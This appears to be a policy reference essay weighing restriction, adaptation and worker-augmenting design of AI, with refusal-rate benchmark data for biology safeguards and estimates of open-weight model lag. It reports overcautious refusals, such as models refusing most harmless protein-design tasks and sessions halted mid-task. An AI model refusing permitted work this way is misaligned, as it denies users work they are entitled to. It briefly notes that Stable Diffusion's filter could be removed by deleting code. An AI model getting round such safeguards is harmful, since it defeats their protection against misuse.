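# Choosing between restricting AI capabilities, mitigating their harms and designing AI to augment workers

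## The three responses and where each one acts

An AI system that does something useful can often do something harmful too, and governments, companies and public institutions can respond in broadly three ways. They can restrict the capability, so that fewer systems have it or fewer people can access it. They can let it spread and change society so that the capability does less damage. Or they can redesign the system, or the work people do with it, so that it supports people instead of replacing them.

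The choice differs from case to case. A model with expert knowledge of virology might help someone build a biological weapon. A model that writes competent essays lets students hand in work they didn't do. A model that answers customers' complaints lets a company employ fewer people to answer them.

Researchers have mostly compared the options two at a time. Those who study misuse compare restricting AI capabilities with adapting to them, while labour economists compare steering the technology with compensating workers who lose out. Anyone choosing among the options needs to draw on both debates, because the same general-purpose model can be misused and can also leave workers worse off.

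### What each response is, and who can choose it

*Capability restriction* is any measure that changes what AI systems can do or who can use them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a wide range of such measures. A developer can remove material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images when it built the image generator DALL-E 2. It can also filter prompts and answers, or check its customers against lists of known scammers. Governments can act earlier in the supply chain by controlling chips, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of AI hardware to China. These decisions therefore belong mainly to developers and to the legislatures and agencies that can compel them, while a school has almost no say.

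*Adaptation* means changes outside the AI system that reduce harm once a capability has spread. Far more people can choose it. A legislature can make a harmful use a crime, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, a university can replace a take-home essay with an exam, and an employer can retrain staff. A school that bans chatbots from its exams is also adapting, because the ban changes the exam but not the model or its availability. *Resilience* is a society's capacity to adapt in these ways, withstand harm and recover from it.

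Many writers call this "mitigation", which is confusing because the word has at least three meanings. Climate specialists use it for cutting emissions at the source. Anderljung and Hazell use "mitigate harm" for what people do after a misuse has happened, such as labelling fake images on a social network. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count the filtering of training data, which is a restriction, among "technical mitigations" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

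*Augmentation* is the use or design of AI that makes a person more capable at a task or opens new tasks to them. Its opposite is *automation*, in which AI does the task in the person's place. Often the same model can serve for either. A company can let it reply to customers directly, or have it look up the account and suggest a reply to an employee, who decides what to send. Developers make this choice when they decide which product to build, employers when they set up the work, and schools when they pick a tutoring program that gives hints over one that gives answers. Legislatures can tilt all of these decisions with money. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, consider tax reform and targeted investment in health care and education, among other measures. (These three economists use "labor-augmenting" more narrowly, for tools that make workers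 more effective at tasks they already do, such as an electrician's powered cable stripper. They keep "pro-worker" for technologies that make human expertise more valuable.)

### The chain from development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it does into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy and writes to a particular victim to get passwords or confidential information.

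| Stage | What happens in the example | What someone can do about it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal messages | Leave the capability out, or make the model likelier to refuse harmful requests | Restriction |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available, to the criminal among others | Release it in stages, offer it only through an interface the company controls, cut off customers who break the terms | Restriction |
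| Use | The criminal automates messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Make the names and contact details of staff harder to find | Adaptation |
| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal gets into sensitive files | Train staff, install phishing warnings, let very few people open such files and only with a colleague's approval | Adaptation |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Keep some false documents on the servers, give staff who know the weapon less reason to work for that state | Adaptation |

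Each measure acts just before the stage in its row. Bernardi and colleagues call the measures at development and diffusion "capability-modifying interventions". The later measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

People draw the line between restriction and adaptation in different places. Anderljung and Hazell count the non-AI things an attacker needs, such as the ingredients of a poison, among the capabilities that a government can restrict. On the five-stage chain, a control on ingredients comes just before use and counts as adaptation, since it leaves the AI system alone. The label matters when two people argue about whether "restriction" works, because one of them may be crediting restriction with the work of customs officers and laboratory suppliers.

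The distinction between initial harm and impact matters most for jobs. Bernardi and colleagues point out that someone who loses a job to AI might receive compensation larger than the lost wage, and so end up better off, at least financially, even though the harm has happened. In a cheating case, the initial harm might be a grade that the student did not earn, and the impact might be a nurse who cannot calculate a dose, or employers who stop trusting the degree. The same case could also be divided into stages differently, since any real case contains far more than five steps. Bernardi and colleagues suggest choosing one particular use, harm or impact and working out the other stages from there.

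Climate policy makes a similar distinction. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions tackles the risk at its source, as capability restriction does, while adaptation, such as building a sea wall, reduces the damage from the warming that still happens. Governments pay for both, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. The parallel gives good reason to think the two responses can be combined, but it is weaker in other respects. Emissions are cumulative, so one country's cuts help even if its neighbour makes none, whereas a single developer who publishes a model can undo much of what others achieved by withholding theirs. Bernardi and colleagues also note that AI often contributes to harm far less directly and predictably than emissions contribute to climate change.

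Augmentation has no row in the table because the chain shows where to interrupt a process. It acts at development, when a developer decides what to build, and again at deployment, when an employer or school puts the system to use. Restriction acts at nearly the same points, so the two are easy to confuse. But restriction removes a capability or keeps it from certain people, while augmentation leaves the capability in place and redirects how people develop and apply it. The closest analogy in climate policy is probably a wind turbine, which cuts emissions at the source and still supplies electricity.

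Some measures could go on either side. Rymon (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to AI Human-Labor Automation*, applies the framework to jobs and discusses both steering AI development toward capabilities that complement people and requiring a human in the loop. Bernardi and colleagues had listed human-in-the-loop rules as adaptation, partly because they can ensure that AI augments human decision-makers instead of strictly replacing them. Such a law does not restrict the model itself, but developers who want to sell to the organisations it binds will design their systems to comply.

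### Three kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Biological weapons come under malicious use, and effects on the labour market under systemic risks. These categories are sensible for a survey but give little help in choosing a response. This reference uses its own grouping, based on how a system's harmful use relates to its ordinary use, because most restrictions depend on telling the two apart.

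A biological weapon is the clearest case of a *rare malicious use*. Very few people want one, and nearly everything people ask a model about biology is far from what a weapon-maker would need, which makes filtering feasible. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its announcement *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newer biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than the filters it first launched with Claude Fable 5. That figure measures false alarms, not how many dangerous requests get through. Research questions are harder to filter because a vaccine scientist and an attacker may ask the same thing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

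At that point Anthropic screens users instead of questions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a single model offered under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This is a restriction at the diffusion stage of the chain, and it can work in principle because advanced virology has few enough legitimate users to check.

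Cheating is a *common use that defeats an institution's purpose*. A student who means to cheat and a student who wants to see what a good essay looks like can type the same request and get the same essay. The first is cheating because of the rule attached to the assignment, which usually doesn't appear in the text that a filter processes. Anderljung and Hazell make this argument about other misuses. A phishing email reads much like a marketing email, and a security professional has good reason to ask how to hack a network. The argument seems to apply more strongly to cheating, since essays, summaries and worked solutions are a large part of what people legitimately want from a language model. A filter strict enough to stop cheating would make the model much less useful to everyone else.

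Developers can still help schools. Anthropic now puts an invisible statistical watermark into the text its newest models produce, and it offers a detection tool to educational organisations and others. But a watermark can only help a school notice the use afterwards, not stop anyone from getting the essay.

When AI displaces workers, the harm comes from its intended and profitable use. An employer who replaces a worker with AI does so openly to save money, and the system works as its developer meant it to. This does not really fit Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", because the employer's aim is to lower costs and the job loss is a consequence. A filter cannot block the harm and keep the benefit, because the automated reply that takes away one person's income also gives a customer a cheaper service. Replacing workers is also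 not a fringe use of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is central to the company's charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Rymon thinks that a government can slow automation in the short term through measures aimed at the technology, but that significant automation will come regardless. This kind of harm is also easy to overcount, because plenty of jobs exposed to AI may survive. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on training for work, distinguishes exposure, where AI is advancing in abilities that an occupation relies on, from displacement, a net fall in the demand for labour once all the effects have combined.

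The kinds overlap. Spear phishing is as malicious as a weapons plot, but its text looks as ordinary as a student's essay, so a filter handles it badly. In a mixed case like this, the choice of response depends less on the user's malice than on whether a developer can observe anything that distinguishes bad requests from good ones.

### Dual use and open-weight models

Even for weapons, two things limit what a restriction can do. One is *dual use*, meaning that the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers altered MegaSyn, a machine-learning system that generates candidate molecules for new drugs. MegaSyn normally penalises molecules that it predicts to be toxic. The researchers reversed this by swapping a 1 and a 0, and within a few hours a 2015 MacBook had produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted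 lethality above that of known chemical warfare agents such as VX. Someone would still have to make the molecules. But drug designers need to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, so removing that ability would also damage the search for medicines. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "misuse-use tradeoff" for the balance between the harm a measure prevents and the beneficial use it blocks.

The other limit comes from *open-weight models*, whose parameters (or "weights", the numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models released with all their data and code and no conditions. They also give good reasons for publishing weights. People can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and a small team can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company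 serves. But nobody can recall the weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses control over diffusion, one of the five stages in the chain. Output filters, customer checks and separate tiers like Fable and Mythos all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. After publication, the only remaining protections are adaptation and the developer's choices about what to leave out of the model in training. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so even if a developer never publishes its weights, others may soon openly release the capabilities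 it is withholding.

All this suggests an order for the decision. The first question is whether a restriction would prevent more harm than it would cause by blocking good uses, because a measure that fails this test is not worth defending. If it passes, the second question is whether the restriction can hold, for how long, and how much liberty people would have to give up to make it hold. How long it can hold is also an estimate of the time left to adapt, so the third question is what a society should prepare before the capability is widespread, and who should prepare it. The last question is whether the system's design adds to what a person can do or replaces the person. This question hardly arises for a biological weapon, but it may matter more than the others for an essay or a clerk's job, and someone will have to ask it again each time the systems improve.

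## Weighing the harm a restriction prevents against the uses it blocks

Whether a restriction is worth the good uses it blocks depends on how much harm the misuse does and how well the restriction blocks attackers without blocking legitimate users, such as medical students. Anderljung and Hazell combine these quantities in a formula for the misuse-use tradeoff.

### The formula

The formula multiplies two ratios. The *Value Ratio* compares the total harm people do with a capability to the total good they get from it, before anyone restricts it:

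Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

At a Value Ratio of 1, the capability does as much harm as good, and above 1, society would be better off without it. The totals for harm and good both include effects on third parties. If academics lose access to the most advanced models, for example, everyone else loses their scrutiny of those models. On the harm side, Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it, which would make email less valuable.

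The *Targetedness Ratio* compares how hard a restriction hits misuse with how hard it hits legitimate use:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

A filter that catches 80% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses scores 80 on the percentages. The effect terms cover what happens to a request after the filter catches it, which may not be a refusal. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when Claude Fable 5's biology filter catches a request, the request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model. A nurse with a question about a lab result still gets an answer and loses only part of its value. Someone who wants help with a weapon should lose much more, which raises the score.

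When all the terms are multiplied, the score equals the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value of the uses it blocks. The two are equal at a score of 1, and a restriction that scores lower does more damage than it prevents.

The 2023 preprint's wording defines targetedness as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm, which is the inverse of its own equation. By that definition, the filter above would score 0.0125 instead of 80, and better filters would score lower. Anderljung and Hazell almost certainly meant the equation, since they later describe measures with little or no effect on legitimate use as having a high Targetedness Ratio. They published a version in *AI & Society* in 2025, with Moritz von Knebel as third author. Its revised abstract gives no definition, so it doesn't show whether the journal text corrects the wording, which is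 worth checking before quoting the definition.

### Two examples with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up to show how the formula behaves, so they aren't evidence of how large the real risks are. Both examples assume that catching a request removes all of its harm or all of its value, so the effect terms cancel out.

| | Biology questions | Writing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate uses | 10 million, worth $2 each | 100 million, worth $1 each |
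| Misuses | 5, with an expected harm of $10 million each | 30 million, costing $0.50 each |
| Value Ratio | $50 million ÷ $20 million = 2.5 | $15 million ÷ $100 million = 0.15 |
| Filter | Catches 80% of misuses, blocks 1% of uses | Catches 60% of misuses, blocks 30% of uses |
| Targetedness Ratio | 80 | 2 |
| Harm prevented | $40 million | $9 million |
| Value of uses lost | $200,000 | $30 million |
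| Score | 2.5 × 80 = 200 | 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 |

The harm the biology filter prevents far outweighs the uses it blocks, even though it blocks 100,000 harmless questions to catch four misuses, or 25,000 false alarms per catch. The writing filter blocks 30 million legitimate requests to catch 18 million misuses, fewer than two false alarms per catch, yet it does much more harm than good. The ratio of false alarms to catches therefore can't show whether a filter is justified without an estimate of what each catch is worth. To break even, the writing filter would have to keep catching 60% of misuses while blocking no more than 9% of legitimate requests, which would be difficult because the two kinds of request can be word for word the same.

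A high score doesn't mean a restriction is the best one available. Refusing every biology question would also pass, with a score of 2.5, because it would prevent all $50 million of harm and lose $20 million of use. But compared with the filter, this ban would prevent only $10 million more in harm and lose $19.8 million more in use. The ratio is useful for ruling out restrictions that do more harm than good. To choose among the rest, it is better to subtract the value lost from the harm prevented.

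If half the misusers switch to an unfiltered model once blocked, the effect on misuse halves, and the scores drop to 100 for biology and 0.15 for writing. The biology filter would still score 2 if 99 out of 100 misusers switched. If half of the blocked biologists also find an equally good model elsewhere, the biology score returns to 200, although the filter still prevents only $20 million of harm. This is another reason to look at the difference as well as the ratio. How many misusers can switch depends on how quickly the capability spreads.

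### Three conditions and three cases

Few people who face this choice will have numbers for every term, so Anderljung and Hazell also describe three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability: later measures fall short, the harm is large, and a targeted way to restrict the capability exists. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary of the paper, says restrictions are most justified when "some or all" of these conditions hold.

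By default, they prefer measures that act later. A developer who blocks a request has to guess what the person will do with the answer, while a court or a social network can look at what the person actually did. A rule that a language model may never write about violence also stops novelists from using it for violent scenes. This is partly why the police mostly investigate crimes instead of trying to pre-empt them. Nuclear weapons are the standard exception. Defending against them is difficult, and deterring their use by threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who has them.

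The formula has no term for this condition, but the numerator should reflect it by counting only the harm that later measures would fail to stop. If screening of DNA orders and ordinary police work would prevent 90% of the harm in the biology example anyway, the filter's score falls from 200 to 20.

The harm from an AI capability can outweigh its benefits, as with DeepNude, an application that edited photographs of people to make them appear naked. A blunt restriction is acceptable in that case because it blocks few uses worth keeping. The harm can also be large but smaller than the benefits, as Anderljung and Hazell think may be true of AI for drug discovery. It is then worth spending a lot of money on a restriction that targets the harmful uses more precisely.

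Some targeted measures hardly affect ordinary users. A developer can watch for accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious material, which is more reliable than judging a single request. It can also make outputs traceable, so that others can act later. Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection often works best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how many innocent users the system flags.

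*Toxin prediction* comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Limiting the damage from a chemical attack is difficult because an attacker has many possible targets, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering drug-discovery models only through an interface that the developer controls. The developer could then withhold compounds above a certain predicted toxicity, record who generated what, and approve exceptions for researchers who work on countermeasures. However, the two researchers who turned the drug-discovery system MegaSyn towards toxins had built it from public data and software, so others could train their own without these controls. Anderljung and Hazell still see value in reducing the number of people able to cause harm, but they think controls outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, probably matter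 more.

Filters work less well against harmful images. Someone who wants a picture of a dead horse can ask for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while a filter that looks for forbidden words may block a request for a swimmer doing the breast stroke. Anderljung and Hazell expect such filters to produce many more false positives than true positives. They prefer invisible watermarks, or a distinct fingerprint in every copy of a model so that investigators can trace an image back to a user. These measures leave the capability in place and help social networks label or remove the pictures afterwards.

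Spear phishing is even harder to filter, because the text looks ordinary and a determined criminal can retrain a model to write it anyway. Detecting AI-written text was not much help in 2023, when a classifier from OpenAI caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Anderljung and Hazell doubted that this ratio, about 2.9, was targeted enough. They see some use in logging suspicious requests and investigating the accounts that keep making them, but they suspect that the recipient's email system offers the best protection. It can, for instance, flag a sender's address that closely resembles one in the contact list, which works just as well when a human wrote the message.

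### How often safeguards refuse legitimate users

Anderljung and Hazell ended their paper by asking for empirical estimates of the tradeoff. The share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks is probably the easiest part to measure, and several groups measured it for biology in 2026.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks in three versions. For example, a model might be asked to design a protein that binds to a harmless human protein, to a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or to a toxin or other agent under strict controls. Overall, the models refused 20.0% of the harmless versions, but thirteen models refused 6% or fewer and the other six refused at least 32%.

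| Model | Harmless version refused | Most sensitive version refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1.0 |

The ratio in the last column only roughly approximates the one in the formula, since even the most sensitive prompts describe legitimate research. It is still informative about Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every prompt in the most sensitive group. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.5 but could not refuse any more of the most sensitive ones. Kimi K2.6 hardly distinguished between the versions.

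Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse, and tried each one five times on each model. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Misusers blocked by one company could switch to another, so the assumption that only half of them do may overstate how much harm the filter prevents.

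These were specialist tasks, and results for biology in general look better. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless questions, and that models can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more of biology as a whole. The specialist and general results are compatible if wrongful refusals fall mainly on experts, and there is direct evidence of this from chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is written at expert level. Larger versions of the filter made fewer of these mistakes for the same degree of protection, so the problem may shrink as filters improve. Developers often report a single refusal rate instead, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does for the first week of live traffic.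 If few customers ask expert questions, that rate can be low even when the filter wrongly refuses many of those questions.

One problem is that safeguards respond to wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on routine research and on concealed threats, and found that a routine task containing a flagged keyword might be refused while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went unnoticed. A filter like this does badly on both parts of the Targetedness Ratio, the harm prevented and the uses blocked. Refusal rates also varied widely between companies, which *BioSecBench-Refusal* interprets as a lack of consensus on how much research value to give up for safety.

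A low rate of wrongful refusals doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmful requests. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test built on biological sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences and none of the toxins. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, therefore measures wrongful refusals and harmful compliance together. *BioFirewall* also measures both, and its figures are the closest to a measured ratio of true positives to false positives. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, a ratio of 2.2. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of harmless sequences, a ratio of 11.5.

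If those ratios carried over to real safeguards, a safeguard with a ratio of 2.2 would be worth having wherever the Value Ratio was above about 0.45, and one with a ratio of 11.5 wherever it was above about 0.09. Better targeting therefore makes restriction worthwhile for much milder misuses. However, a model may refuse a sequence without identifying it, so a refusal does not prove that the model recognised a hazard.

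Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it accepted a very high rate of wrongful refusals because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also wanted to avoid holding back the whole model for weeks or months while the filter improved, which would have made users outside biology wait too. Applying the formula only to biology can miss this second reason. Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026 and cut wrongful refusals by 85%, but the remaining rate is unclear without the starting rate. An 85% cut would leave 13.5% if the starting rate was 90%, or 3% if it was 20%.

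### Where the formula misleads

In the biology example, an expected harm of $10 million per misuse could mean that each misuse reliably does about $10 million of damage, or that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe and otherwise does nothing. The formula gives both cases a score of 200. But in the second case, five misuses a year would cause a catastrophe only about once in 20,000 years. In nearly every year, the filter would annoy 100,000 people without preventing any harm that anyone could identify. If the true chance of catastrophe is ten times lower, the score is 20, and if it is ten times higher, the score is 2,000. Ordinary experience will not show which estimate is right. A government might also reasonably pay more than the expected value to avoid a disaster from which society could not recover.

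Other kinds of evidence can narrow the range somewhat. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a framework by Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry with three stages: whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. For phishing or cheating, investigators can count actual uses. For a biological weapon, they have to rely mostly on tests of what the model can do, which give little indication of how many people will try. It therefore makes more sense to ask how low the expected harm would have to be for the filter not to be worthwhile. In the example, that threshold is $50,000 per misuse, and a policymaker who is confident that the true figure is higher doesn't need to know it exactly.

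The value of legitimate use is also hard to estimate. A customer can pay far less for an answer than it is worth to a patient years later. The formula also uses the average value of all uses, but the uses that a filter blocks may differ greatly from the average. Suppose that half of the $20 million of value in the biology example comes from the 100,000 blocked questions, because professional researchers ask them. The average question is still worth $2, but the filter now destroys $10 million of value instead of $200,000, and the true score is 4. The chemistry results suggest that this is a realistic concern, as do those of Weidener and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of harmless tasks in predicting protein structures but 83.6% in designing enzymes. They add that a refusal partway through an automated research process can stop the whole process, so blocking one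 request may destroy much more value than that of a single answer.

A single score also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The whole public gains from a lower risk of an epidemic, while the filter mostly burdens biologists. Constantin reported that before the August update to Fable 5, users complained of harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and of sessions that stopped mid-task. Vetted access can restore some of what researchers lose, but not equally. In September 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States, so a vaccine researcher in Kenya could not use it. Restrictions can hurt the developer too. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and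 safeguards*, 2026). A company that considers only its own customers will therefore tend to restrict too little, while an agency that answers only for disasters will tend to restrict too much.

Job displacement does not fit the formula because it is not misuse, so the ratio has no numerator. One could count each lost job as a harm, but then a rule that blocks a tenth of automated customer replies would cut both harm and benefit by about a tenth. The Targetedness Ratio would stay near 1 however the rule was written, and the score would reduce to the Value Ratio, which only compares the total harm from automation with its total benefit. That comparison cannot help decide which jobs to protect, how to share the gains, or whether a different design would have kept the worker and still served the customer.

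## Judging whether a restriction can hold, for how long and at what cost to liberty

A restriction that prevents more harm than it causes is worth keeping only while it works. A filter, for example, stops protecting anyone once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. How long that takes depends on how quickly the capability gets cheaper to build and how soon someone publishes a model that has it.

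### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* follows the most advanced systems of the day, as when a government wants to limit how many companies can build the largest models. Those systems stay expensive, so the government only has to watch a few very large projects. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of reaching that level drops over time, so more people can reach it every year. Preventing misuse means aiming at a fixed capability, because a terrorist only needs a model good enough for the attack.

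Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI task does keep shrinking. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The research organisation Epoch AI puts this lag at a year or less for general performance, in a 2025 finding listed in its *Open-weight models*.

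The cost falls because researchers find training methods that need less computation, because chips get cheaper, and because a newcomer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes is:

Years = log(cost today ÷ target cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to build today and a small criminal group could afford it at $100,000. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which takes about 6.3 years if costs fall threefold a year and 3 years if they fall tenfold.

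Current estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithms vary widely. Bengio and colleagues put it at two- to sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a factor of about 3.5 from the length of tasks models can complete, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the price of running a model rather than training one. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that algorithms account for about threefold of that. The highest estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned about AI escaping human control, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

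| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bengio and colleagues, low end | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | 6.3 |
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | Bengio and colleagues, high end | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, high end | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.7 |

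The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those near threefold mostly measure efficiency gains in the main stage of training. The MIRI figure measures how few resources a latecomer needs to match a score that someone else has already reached, including with help from distillation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post thought 60 too high and 3 too low for this purpose, which seems about right. Policymakers care about latecomers, so they should probably plan around the faster half of the estimates in the table.

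The last part of the fall in cost may take longer than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new network architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as the amount of computation grows, so someone with $100,000 to spend would gain less from them than a company with $100 million.

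Any law that identifies dangerous models by the computation used to train them becomes less effective as training needs less computation. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released about six months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times fewer. A rule for models above 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but missed Kimi K2.5, which was just as capable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that the approach would fail once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a dangerous model.

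### How soon an open-weight model catches up

An attacker doesn't have to train a model if a company with $100 million trains one and publishes the weights. So the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first open-weight one, usually sets a much shorter limit on how long a restriction can hold than the cost curve does.

The latest measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next open release. Three earlier flagship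 releases, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, had launched between 71 and 130 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. This counts an open model as having caught up when the closed one is not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average is six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't practise for, and because closed companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

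The lag also depends on the skill. For cyberattacks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with closed models from half a year earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute put the gap at four to seven months. None of these figures is specific to biology, so estimating how long a virology filter will hold would require testing open-weight models on virology.

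A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. Epoch AI also reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

How long a restriction can last depends on who cooperates. After 93 days, a $100 million capability still costs about $56 million if costs fall tenfold a year, or $76 million if they fall threefold. The first groups to publish are therefore well-funded companies, which a government could in principle regulate. But the best US open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States had banned only its own companies from publishing weights, the lag would still have been 93 days, because China's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained available. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns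 for open software, says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban that China joined could have roughly doubled the lag, to 177 days if Ergo was still published and possibly longer if it wasn't.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation*, a strategy modeled on nuclear policy, aims to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more actors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose it as one of three parts of a national security strategy for AI, along with deterring rival states from reckless projects and staying economically and militarily competitive. They expect capable AI to let terrorists and small rogue states engineer biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They think advanced chips now play a role similar to that of uranium in the nuclear era, when the states that controlled it could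 decide who got a bomb.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three approaches. *Compute security* means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers, for instance by tracking shipments or building location checks into the chips. *Information security* means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft, including by a company's own employees. *Safeguards* are technical measures that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that every nation has an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists. Rivals such as the United States and China might therefore cooperate on terrorism even while they compete on everything else, which matters a great deal given who publishes the best open-weight models.

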